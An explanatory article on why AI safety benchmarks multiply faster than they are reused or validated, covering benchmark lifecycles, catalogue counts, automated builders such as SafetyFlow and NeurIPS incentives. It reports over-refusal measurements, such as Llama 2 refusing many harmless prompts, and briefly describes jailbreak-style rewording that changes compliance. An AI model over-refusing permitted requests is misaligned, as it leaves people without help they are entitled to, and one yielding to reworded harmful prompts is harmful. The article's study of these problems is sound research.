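# Why AI safety benchmarks multiply faster than they are reused or validated

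## What is a safety benchmark, and what happens to it after publication?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, published so that people can compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where it referred to a groove that held a support for the levelling rod and gave a reference point for measuring heights. A safety benchmark is meant to show how likely a model is to cause or assist harm, for example through bias, deception or help with dangerous tasks. The models tested are mostly large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

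Researchers have published hundreds of safety benchmarks since 2018. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, and found that model developers and popular test collections used only a small fraction of them. To understand why the rest go unused, and whether that matters, it helps to follow one benchmark from its creation onward.

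### The life of an invented benchmark

Suppose three university researchers create a benchmark called Refuse-200 to measure how readily chatbots help people do harm. They write 200 harmful requests, send them to a dozen models, and use another language model to classify each response as a refusal or not. A model's score is its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines.

For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and other benchmark users, and divided a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Design starts with choosing a risk. "Harmful requests" is too vague to test, so the Refuse-200 team has to pick topics, perhaps ten of them with twenty requests each. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a real benchmark built much like Refuse-200, uses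 44 narrow topics, partly because a broad heading such as "illegal activities" covers different things in different countries. Hate speech, for example, can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. Narrow topics also let a user who thinks it acceptable for chatbots to give legal advice ignore that topic and keep the others.

The team then needs items, which are the individual prompts, questions or tasks in a benchmark. Refuse-200 has 200 of them. The team can write items by hand or have a model write them. Röttger and colleagues describe a real set of 200 harmful questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team can also recycle items, which means building the new benchmark from ones that somebody else has already published. Xie and colleagues started from ten earlier datasets, found too few usable requests on many topics, and wrote new ones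 until every topic had ten. Of their 440 finished items, 26 were identical to an earlier one.

Wherever the items come from, they stand in for the much larger set of requests that people might make. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about benchmarks in general. A model that refuses 180 of the 200 requests scores 90%. If the 200 were a random sample of all possible harmful requests, the margin of error on that score would be about four percentage points either way. But they are the requests that three people happened to think of, and no formula gives the error that this adds.

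A judge then decides whether each response counts as safe, which here means deciding whether it is a refusal. The judge can be a person, a rule or a model. People are the most trusted judges but also the slowest. A rule that searches for "I'm sorry" costs nothing, but it misclassifies the response whenever a model apologises and then supplies the instructions anyway. Xie and colleagues count such a response as compliance, and a response that opens with "Sure" but contains nothing useful as a refusal. They collected more than 7,000 human labels and trained a small model on some of them. They reported that the model reached over 80% agreement with people, about the same as much larger models, and took roughly ten seconds to judge a full run of the benchmark. The Refuse-200 team would do something similar on a smaller budget.

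Judge models still make odd mistakes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) includes a case where a chatbot faithfully translated a harmful text without a warning. One judge model labelled the translation unsafe, matching the reference label, but another labelled it safe.

The team now scores its dozen models, writes a paper, and uploads the requests and code to GitHub or Hugging Face, where other researchers can download them. Good documentation explains how the team chose the items, how to run the judge, and how not to interpret the score. Many authors stop working on the benchmark at this point, when it has barely begun to be useful to anyone else.

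### After publication

Reuse means running a published benchmark, or part of one, to evaluate models in work other than the paper that introduced it. For example, *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring safety, took its harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and its judge from SORRY-Bench, then averaged the judge's labels of 1 (the model helped) and 0 (it did not). A researcher who runs Refuse-200 on a new model is also reusing it, and can compare the result with the original dozen scores. Copying fifty of its requests into a new benchmark is recycling, and the resulting scores can't be compared with any earlier ones.

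Refuse-200 might also become part of a benchmark suite, a collection of benchmarks run under one set of procedures. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a suite whose test for excessive refusal puts several datasets of innocent prompts through the same steps, with the same judge model, and combines the results into a single score. Through a suite, a benchmark can gain users who have never read its paper.

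Refuse-200's creators would probably be happiest to see it in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model at its release. These documents are long. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that the model gave harmless responses to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models. Refuse-200 covers the same subject. But a developer can report such results without running any outside benchmark, and in a later card Anthropic refers to "our standard set of safety evaluations".

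Meanwhile, the company behind Refuse-200's judge model withdraws that model, a software update breaks the scoring code, and a user points out that request 57 is harmless. Maintenance means keeping a benchmark's code, items, judge and documentation working and current after publication. Someone has to do this work, but by now two of the three authors may have left the university.

Software fixes can't prevent every kind of ageing in a benchmark. If, after two years, every leading model refuses at least 198 of the 200 requests, the benchmark has reached saturation, meaning that the best models score so alike near the top that it no longer separates them. The models may have become safer, or they may have become good at refusing blunt requests in plain English. When Xie and colleagues reworded their items in 20 ways, using slang, misspellings, other languages and simple codes, the rate at which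 models complied changed considerably.

A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that its items, or close copies, appear in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web, and the 200 requests are on a public website. A model trained on all 200 paired with refusals may refuse them but help with a similar request that isn't in the benchmark. Authors can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and leave it out of training, but Reuel and colleagues note that authors cannot make developers do so. The meaning of a request can also change after publication, for example when a slang word for a drug falls out of use or a legislature legalises the drug.

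At some point the authors should revise or withdraw Refuse-200. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step procedure: assess the damage, publish a report with reasons and alternatives, and notify users. Leaked items or a few wrong labels may require only repairs and a new version number. A task that no longer matters, or an assumption that no longer holds, usually calls for retirement, which means declaring that the benchmark should no longer be used. Without that declaration, an abandoned benchmark stays online and looks much like a current one. Under the proposal, government agencies or industry panels can also make the declaration, because some benchmarks have no one left to do it.

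The construct validity of Refuse-200 has been an open question since its first day. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property the benchmark is said to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim, which shows where the reasoning is weak. Here the phenomenon is willingness to assist harm, the task is responding to 200 requests, the metric is the refusal rate, and the claim, made later in a press release, is that model A is safer than model B. Each step needs an argument. Validation means gathering evidence that a benchmark has construct validity. For Refuse-200, it might mean checking whether models with high refusal rates also give less help to people who pursue the same aims over a long conversation. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that claims about AI systems often fail to match what the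 benchmark measured.

### Citing, running and relying on a benchmark

People mean at least three things when they call a benchmark "widely used." The least demanding is that other papers cite it. Xie and colleagues, for example, cite fourteen earlier works in one sentence of their introduction to show that many safety benchmarks exist, and a citation of that kind doesn't require running the benchmark.

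Running a benchmark means sending its items to a model and recording the score. The reason for running it may have little to do with whether the model is safe. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) ran the 100 harmful prompts of the JailbreakBench benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to try out a statistical method. This counts as reuse, but as far as the paper shows, nobody used the result to make a decision about GPT-4o mini.

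People rely on a score when they make a decision because of it, such as delaying a release, choosing a supplier or opening an investigation. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built around harmless questions that sound dangerous, contributed to a small decision of this kind. An early version of the paper reported that Llama 2, a model from Meta, refused many such questions. In response to this and other criticism, Meta's team removed the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that came with it. Benchmarks may also influence larger decisions. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

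A benchmark's citations, its use by developers and its influence on regulators don't always go together. Hundreds of papers can cite a benchmark that no developer runs, and a regulator can rely on one that hardly anyone cites. Citations are by far the easiest of the three to count, which is a reason for caution when someone offers a citation count as proof of use.

### How safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks

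A capability benchmark measures how well a model does something, such as solving equations or writing code. Its items often have a right answer, and a higher score is better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, call such tests descriptive and safety benchmarks normative. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 knows far more than its GPT-2 and writes more coherently, but it may be less safe because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

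The line between safety and capability benchmarks is not always clear. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, separates tests of capability from tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and of safeguards (whether people can get around its protections). It places refusal testing under safeguards. A test of hacking skill is a capability test in form, but someone may run it only to learn how dangerous a model could be, in which case a high score is a bad result.

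Even experts disagree about what counts as harm, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as a typical case of a property without an agreed definition. It is much easier to agree on whether a model refused. In *XSTest*, pairs of human annotators gave the same label (full refusal, partial refusal or compliance) to between 94% and 98% of responses, depending on the model. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judge models to label responses from 21 language models. The judges gave stable results for refusals of benign prompts but differed substantially over which responses were harmful. This partly explains why refusal rates are so popular, even though they measure harm only indirectly.

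That step matters because a program that answers "I can't help with that" to every prompt scores 100% on Refuse-200. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". *XSTest* therefore pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that differ by a few words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and how to kill a person. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused 21.6%. A model from the company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

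One might expect the two faults to trade off, so that a model which refuses too much at least does little harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between them across their 21 models (r = −0.03). Four of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts, show how far apart the two can drift:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts that drew unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
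| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata is both unhelpful and unsafe. Refuse-200 contains no benign prompts, so it would not measure the unhelpfulness shown in the first column. Adding 200 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones could fix this.

A harder problem is that a refusal rate doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, which look like nearly equal scores. But by this method, an estimated one query in about 90,000 is a self-harm request that the model does not refuse, compared with about one in 15,000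 for hateful or toxic requests. The calculation still treats every failure within a topic as equally bad, and it assumes that benchmark items resemble what real users type.

### Who builds them, and who might use them

Refuse-200's university origin is typical. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued in *SafetyPrompts*, 69 came entirely from academic or non-profit authors, 30 entirely from companies, and 45 from mixed teams.

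The possible users are more varied, and they want different things from the same 200 requests. A developer wants quick feedback during training and, later, a result to report. Researchers want to compare their methods with other people's on equal terms. A regulator may use the score as evidence that a company has met a rule, so a disputed label can become a legal argument. Buyers want to know which model to offer their own customers, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists among the readers of test reports whose comments the agency sought. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients would learn something from Refuse-200, but nothing about whether the chatbot gives bad medical advice in answer to innocent questions.

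## How many safety benchmarks are there, and how are so many produced?

Refuse-200 would join at least 210 published safety benchmarks, and probably many more. Nobody has a complete list. Several researchers have compiled partial lists, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

Röttger and colleagues limited their catalogue of 144 datasets to text that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face by mid-December 2024. They defined safety broadly, including bias, toxic language, dangerous advice, moral values and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. They left out images, audio and code generation. Researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets purely for evaluation, so not all of them are benchmarks in the strict sense.

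*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Its scope is even looser and includes a test of short factual answers and one of financial analysis.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks as a sample of a larger field. They searched preprints and the main venues for machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, looking for papers that mention "benchmark" along with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They read in batches until, after 160 benchmarks, they were finding no new methods or kinds of risk, and then read 50 more to make sure.

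*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compiles statistics on 152 text-only safety benchmarks released after 2020. Two newer counts cover AI agents, models that take actions such as sending emails or running code. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of how safely agents behave. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that screening 413 papers yielded 80 benchmarks, including tests of security as well as safety.

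| Source | Total | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 | Open text datasets, June 2018 to December 2024, including some for training |
| Zhu and colleagues | 152 | Text-only safety benchmarks released after 2020 |
| Solanke | 195 | Safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, loosely defined |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 | A sample of English-language papers that introduce a safety benchmark |
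| Li | 40 | Benchmarks of agent behaviour, 2023 to 2026 |
| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* | 80 | Safety and security benchmarks for agents that use tools |

Adding up the rows would count many benchmarks more than once. Still, Röttger and colleagues looked for prompts that suit a chat, so their list probably omits most agent benchmarks. The total may well be above 300, but nobody has merged the lists to check.

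### Did growth continue after 2023?

Both catalogues with yearly figures show a jump in production in 2023. Röttger and colleagues found 9 datasets from 2018 to 2020, then 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Solanke reports a rise of 307% in 2023, to 57 benchmarks, which implies about 14 in 2022. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later.

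After that they disagree. Solanke found an 18% fall in 2024, to about 47 benchmarks, and a steeper fall in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to refining them. Röttger and colleagues counted a record number in 2024 and thought 2025 would very likely break it.

The fall may not be real. If both catalogues were complete, the one with the looser scope should contain more benchmarks from 2024, but it contains about a dozen fewer. Some of this gap comes from whether datasets or papers are counted. The narrower catalogue's website, *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), lists six datasets from a single 2024 paper on making Llama models safer, which would be one entry in a count of papers.

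The search methods differ too. Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references from paper to paper. They rejected keyword search because it returned thousands of results and still missed datasets whose authors never use the word "safety". Solanke explains in detail how to record a benchmark but says little about how to find one, so it is hard to know whether the search covered 2024 and 2025 as thoroughly as 2023.

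Recent benchmarks are also harder to find, because few papers have had time to cite them and searches that follow references tend to miss them. In early April 2025 the SafetyPrompts website listed 149 datasets, only three of them from 2025. At the previous year's pace there would have been about 15. This gap doesn't show that production fell by 80%. Solanke's figure for 2025 may also be too low, though by less, because the catalogue behind it was still growing. An audit in November 2025 covered 176 benchmarks, 19 fewer than the version used in the 2026 paper.

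The apparent rise in 2024 is also uncertain, because the SafetyPrompts website often dates datasets by their conference or journal publication, which can come many months after the preprint. For example, it dates RuLES, a test of whether models follow simple rules, to March 2024, but the preprint came out in November 2023. At least six other datasets that the website dates to 2024 had appeared by the end of 2023: HEx-PHI, XSTest, SafetyBench, Do-Not-Answer, DecodingTrust and Flames. The website lists 41 datasets for 2023 and 63 for 2024, an increase of 54%. Moving these seven datasets to 2023 cuts the increase to 17%.

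I wouldn't treat 17% as the correct figure, since the same correction would also move some 2023 datasets into 2022 and some 2025 datasets into 2024. But a comparison between two adjacent years shouldn't depend so much on seven dates.

Benchmark production most likely rose to roughly three or four times its earlier level in 2023 and stayed high in 2024. The trend after that is unclear. Some of the work may have moved to new kinds of benchmark rather than stopped. Li describes a proliferation of agent-safety benchmarks since late 2023, and a catalogue of chat prompts would include few of them.

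These catalogues also don't show that benchmarks are multiplying faster than safety papers, because none of them includes a count of safety papers. The closest comparison is with language model benchmarks as a whole. Bean and colleagues took their 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, and the number rose every year up to 2024. The growth in safety benchmarks may just be part of that wider increase.

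### Cheap ways to make a benchmark

About half of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued (70 of 144) are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who released them. Writing a dataset by hand need not take long, as the smallest has only 40 prompts, which test whether a model will produce hate speech. For larger datasets, researchers usually try to avoid writing every item.

The oldest way is to use templates. A researcher writes a sentence with gaps, such as "I am a [description] who is [description]", and a program fills the gaps from a list. HolisticBias, a bias benchmark, uses 26 templates and about 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 test cases. Researchers used templates to make 26 of the 144 datasets, including almost half of those on bias. Templates suit bias tests well because a researcher can change only the group a sentence mentions and see whether the model's response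 changes.

Researchers can also ask a model to write the items. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, 21 consist entirely of model-written prompts or questions, most often from a version of GPT-3.5. Others mix human and machine work. For one dataset, experts wrote a small set of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a Llama model expanded it to 1,000. The practice is also common outside safety. Bean and colleagues found model-written items in 31.2% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

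Of the ways to produce new datasets, recycling grew the most. In 2023, 10 of 43 new safety datasets took some or all of their items from older ones. In 2024, 34 of 59 did, and 10 of those consisted entirely of older items. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from an existing benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because they excluded papers that only repackaged earlier benchmarks or barely altered them.

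Röttger and colleagues see the rise in recycling as a sign of "growing maturity". They have a point, since a researcher in 2018 had almost nothing to recycle, and it would be wasteful for each new team to write its own request for bomb-making instructions. But recycling also lets the number of benchmarks grow much faster than the number of different questions in them.

These methods make it easier for newcomers to publish a benchmark. Researchers from 156 institutions produced the 144 datasets, and 101 of those institutions contributed to only one dataset.

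### A benchmark in four days

SafetyFlow, the system Zhu and colleagues built at the Shanghai AI Lab, combines all of these methods except templates. Its seven AI agents each write and run code to complete one stage of the work.

The raw material is a pool of two million harmful texts. Nearly half (47.6%) come from ten existing safety datasets, 30.9% from language models, and 21.5% from Reddit and a collection of web text full of swearing. The agents then work through the pool in order:

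1. The ingestion agent puts the texts into a single format, keeps those in eight languages and drops any shorter than 24 characters. This takes about three minutes.
2. The categorisation agent sorts the texts by topic, in 5.4 hours. Zhu and colleagues first tried letting a model invent the topics, but the results changed too much from run to run. They merged the topic lists of three existing benchmarks instead.
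3. The generation agent finds topics with few prompts and has an "uncensored" model, one that lacks the usual safeguards, write more. At 33.6 hours, this is the slowest stage.
4. The augmentation agent rewrites prompts in different voices, such as an angry teacher or a cheerful gambler, and translates them into the eight languages (20.7 hours).
5. The deduplication agent turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removes prompts that score above 0.75 for similarity to another (4.9 hours).
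6. The filtration agent sends the remaining prompts to a random selection of models and discards any that fail to draw a harmful response (24.6 hours).
7. The dynamic evaluation agent works at the time of testing. It can make prompts harder by putting them into code, changing their tense or surrounding them with irrelevant text (4.7 hours).

The final benchmark has 23,446 prompts, about 1% of the original pool, and took 94 hours to produce on at most eight graphics processors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that comparable benchmarks usually take more than a month. A 5,000-prompt version takes about a day.

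The process is free of human intervention, as they describe it, only once it is running. People chose the sources and built the tools. People also set the similarity threshold, because the agent usually chose 0.9, which let through too many near-copies. The system's overall success rate was 60%, based on ten trials of each agent. Even so, a team could run it three times and finish well within a month.

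Most of the measured gap between safe and unsafe models comes from filtering the prompts. In the filtered benchmark, the safest of 20 models gave harmless responses 33.4 percentage points more often than the least safe. In the unfiltered version, which had 69,436 prompts, the gap was 12.7 points. This makes sense because a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help distinguish them. But it also means that the scores depend on which models the filter used and are a poor measure of how often a model would do harm in ordinary use.

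*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) presents a similar system for models that take images as well as text, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) presents one that generates scenarios for testing agents. Agent scenarios usually take much more work to build than a list of questions, because somebody has to create the files, tools and accounts the agent will use. If automation works well for these scenarios, it could remove one of the few remaining limits on benchmark production.

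### How much of a new benchmark is new?

Safety benchmarks vary widely in how much they copy from earlier datasets. Few of SORRY-Bench's items were exact copies of earlier ones. QHarm, one of the six datasets from the Llama paper, consists entirely of prompts from an older Anthropic dataset.

Safety benchmarks share similar prompts as well as exact copies. Zhu and colleagues compared four benchmarks, removed items that resembled one another, and found that about 30% of each was redundant, except for AIR-Bench, where the figure was 40%. These figures are rough because they depend on how alike two prompts must be to count as duplicates. They also come from a team promoting a deduplication tool. But the history of individual datasets suggests that the overlap is real.

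SALAD-Bench, for example, includes some questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline. SG-Bench in turn includes prompts from SALAD-Bench, according to Röttger. Zhu and colleagues put all three benchmarks into SafetyFlow's pool, so a single question could enter it by three routes. SafetyFlow should remove the extra copies, but a developer who ran all four benchmarks might test a model on the same question four times and report the results as four pieces of evidence.

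SafetyFlow also offers a rough test of how much the newly written material adds. With the generation and augmentation agents switched off, it still produced a benchmark of 18,336 prompts, and the gap between the safest and least safe models was 30.3 points instead of 33.4. So more than 50 hours of writing, rewriting and translating made little difference to how well the benchmark separated models. (The pool already contained plenty of model-written text, so this doesn't show that such text is useless.)

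A benchmark can be worth publishing even if few of its items are original. SG-Bench presents the same harmful requests in several forms, including direct questions, jailbreaks and multiple-choice questions. A model might refuse to explain how to make a weapon but pick out the correct method from four options. Using the same requests in every form is the right way to detect this inconsistency, and new requests would add nothing. Translating existing items can also help, because 113 of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue, and 165 of the 195 in Solanke's, are only in English.

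The range of subjects has widened as well. From 2018 to 2021, 14 of the 25 new safety datasets dealt with social bias. Datasets that each cover a single narrow risk other than bias, such as leaking private information, first appeared in 2022 and made up a quarter of the total in 2024. Some of the growth in numbers therefore comes from researchers testing things that nobody had tested before.

Few safety benchmarks look for unknown dangers. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests of risks that researchers already understood, usually with fixed prompts. Only two had designs that could reveal a kind of failure nobody had anticipated.

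Automation could help with this, but so far it has mostly been used to produce more prompts about familiar risks. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, at least checks for originality. It periodically regenerates a benchmark called SSPBench Safety from a list of topics and drops candidate prompts that are too similar to those in well-known benchmarks. This should keep out copies and close paraphrases, but it won't necessarily produce a new test of safety, because a prompt can pass the filter by asking about a familiar risk in different words.

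## What do conferences and their deadlines reward?

Templates, model-written prompts and recycling let researchers make many benchmarks. One likely reason they want to is that a benchmark can become a paper. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines. Only two of the 144 safety datasets in the catalogue by Röttger and colleagues appeared in journals. In 2021 one of the largest conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), created a separate track for dataset and benchmark papers. If conferences encourage people to make new benchmarks, the effect should be visible there.

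### A track founded because datasets were scarce

In 2021, the founders of the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track thought that researchers were making too few datasets and reusing a few existing ones too much. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that fewer than five accepted papers a year proposed new datasets. Most researchers tested their methods on a handful of famous datasets, because a record score on one of them helped to get a paper accepted.

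Part of the trouble was that NeurIPS reviewers normally don't know who wrote a paper, but a dataset on a university's website reveals its authors. In *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, a 2025 talk, Vanschoren said that reviewers had previously rejected most good dataset work for this reason alone. The new track let authors identify themselves. Its founders had also considered other rewards for dataset work, such as counting online attention, but judged them difficult and settled on "new (old) incentives: NeurIPS papers!" Dataset papers gained the same status as other NeurIPS papers in 2022, when the track's papers began appearing in the main conference proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page.

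Authors responded quickly. Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, counted 484 submissions in the first year, of which the track accepted 174, or 36%. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* gives 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. The acceptance rate in 2024 was 25.3%, which works out at about 460 papers. (Another post from the conference describes submissions as doubling every year through 2024, but the first doubling took two years.)

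Some of this growth comes from the growth of the conference itself. Submissions to the main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). But the track's submissions roughly quadrupled in four years, while the main programme's a little more than doubled in five.

NeurIPS reported that 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets. This doesn't show whether reviewers prefer new datasets to audits or replications, because the conference has not reported the share among submissions. If that share was also 84%, reviewers showed no preference and the figure reflects what authors chose to submit. Authors may have submitted new datasets because they expected reviewers to like them, but the figure doesn't show that either. It also covers every subject in machine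 learning, with no separate figure for safety.

### What reviewers could check

Under the original guidelines, reviewers were to verify that a dataset was accessible and came with documentation, a licence and a plan for hosting and maintenance. Under the founding announcement, authors were responsible for maintenance after publication. Four years later, Vanschoren reported that quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks were no longer accessible. Reviewers can judge a maintenance plan, but their work ends long before anyone knows whether the authors followed it.

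In 2025 the track tightened its rules, requiring authors to put new datasets on a lasting public site and describe them in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. Reviewers received an automatic report on each dataset's description. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 69% found these reports useful or very useful, but 11% had judged only the paper without looking at the dataset.

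Judging a dataset's merit is harder than checking its licence. The 2025 chairs noted that a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than an algorithm, and that its value depends heavily on who is asked. A dataset for a small neglected field might be worth as much as one for a popular problem. The chairs suspected this pushed reviewers' scores up and closer together, making good papers hard to tell from adequate ones. Senior reviewers therefore had to rank the papers in their batch and justify those ranked below the track's average score.

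The conference also surveyed authors, and 851 replied. A quarter of them, about 210, said that review quality needed improvement. Some of these complained that reviewers put methodological novelty ahead of real-world impact, but NeurIPS did not say how many. The survey is therefore thin evidence for this complaint, which people often use to describe the whole problem with benchmark publishing. Of all respondents, 58% thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough. The organisers responded to the point about impact by suggesting that future papers might include a section demonstrating it.

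### The 2026 change

NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. It said that evaluation itself was now an object of study and that datasets should no longer be "endpoints in themselves". It still welcomes new benchmarks "when scientifically justified".

In its call for papers, NeurIPS asks authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. The Refuse-200 team could no longer just present 200 harmful requests and a ranking of a dozen models. It would have to say, for instance, that the refusal rate supports claims about blunt English requests in single messages, that it depends on the judge model labeling responses correctly, and that it does not show how models behave in long conversations. But stating a limitation is much less work than gathering evidence about it, which proper validation requires.

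The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines state that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own." They ask reviewers to consider whether a benchmark fills a meaningful gap, whether another team could run it again, and whether its authors have dealt adequately with saturation. The mandatory checks for datasets cover the Croissant file, information about biases and intended use, access to the data, anonymity, and the automatic report. None of these checks requires evidence that the score measures what the benchmark's authors say it does.

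Audits, replications, studies of saturation and negative results are all explicitly welcome. But a replication has to offer "new insights", for example by showing how an existing evaluation fails. A team that carefully reran an old benchmark and found that it still worked might struggle to meet that standard, even though its result would help people decide whether to trust the benchmark.

The track also accepts papers that reuse existing data to analyse systems, but not results that merely show one model beating another. A ranking of twenty new models on Refuse-200 would probably not be enough, but a finding that the ranking reversed when a different judge model labelled the responses might be. Routine maintenance has no category of its own. The nearest categories are redesigning a benchmark and refining how an evaluation is set up, and neither obviously covers repairing somebody's broken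 scoring code.

Much of what the new call welcomes was already allowed. The 2021 announcement invited audits of existing datasets, and Vanschoren recalls that many of the first year's submissions analysed existing work. One was *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), which studied how researchers use and reuse datasets. The 2025 NeurIPS call also listed audits, yet at most 16% of the papers accepted that year introduced no new dataset, so permission alone had not made such work common.

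The track's experience with metadata suggests that authors are more likely to provide information when it is required. In 2025 most accepted papers included the compulsory basic Croissant description, but very few used an optional extension for recording biases, sensitive content and how the data was collected. For 2026 the conference asked for those fields as well and told reviewers to check them. If authors treat the new questions about claims and assumptions as another form to fill in, the questions may affect how they describe benchmarks more than which papers they write.

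It is too early to know, because neither submission figures for the 2026 track nor separate acceptance rates for new benchmarks and audits appear to be public yet. NeurIPS also listed a separate call for reproducibility work on its *2026 Conference* page, so a count of the track's papers may miss replications submitted elsewhere at the conference.

### Seven months from deadline to conference

The 2026 track followed the same calendar as the main conference:

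| Date in 2026 | Stage | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Papers, data and code due | 0 |
| 29 May | Reviewing begins | 23 |
| 22 July | Authors receive reviews | 77 |
| 10 August | Reviewers finish their discussions | 96 |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision | 141 |
| 6 December | Conference opens in Sydney | 214 |

The opening date comes from the October newsletter of NeurIPS (2026). Meetings in Atlanta and Paris begin three days later.

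AI companies release models much faster than this. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, an audit by Iacono (2026), lists some of the models that companies released or announced between the deadline and the day authors received their reviews: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5. A paper submitted on 6 May could not have tested any of them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counted 139 model releases by 11 companies in 2025. At that rate, about 80 more would appear between the deadline and the conference.

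Readers often wait less than the seven months, because many authors post a preprint well before the conference. The delay mainly makes a paper's scores out of date, while the benchmark itself stays usable. Someone who downloads Refuse-200 in December can run it on a model released that week. Refusal rates are especially prone to going out of date, since Iacono includes refusals among the findings most likely to change when a company updates its model or policy.

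### How old are the tested models?

Three recent studies measured how far published evaluations lag behind the newest models. None is specifically about safety benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide.

Iacono examined 40 studies from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three of the 40 had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer version of a model. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the field as a whole.

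*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covered far more work in a single field. Across 5,775 medical papers that named a model, the average age of the newest model in each paper rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that the age of the models tested in medical studies depended more on which model was chosen than on how long the study took. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives a common explanation for the lag, that research, writing and peer review take time. The median randomised trial did test an older model than the median preprint, at 21 months against three. But 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among families still receiving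 updates, the difference between trials and preprints vanished.

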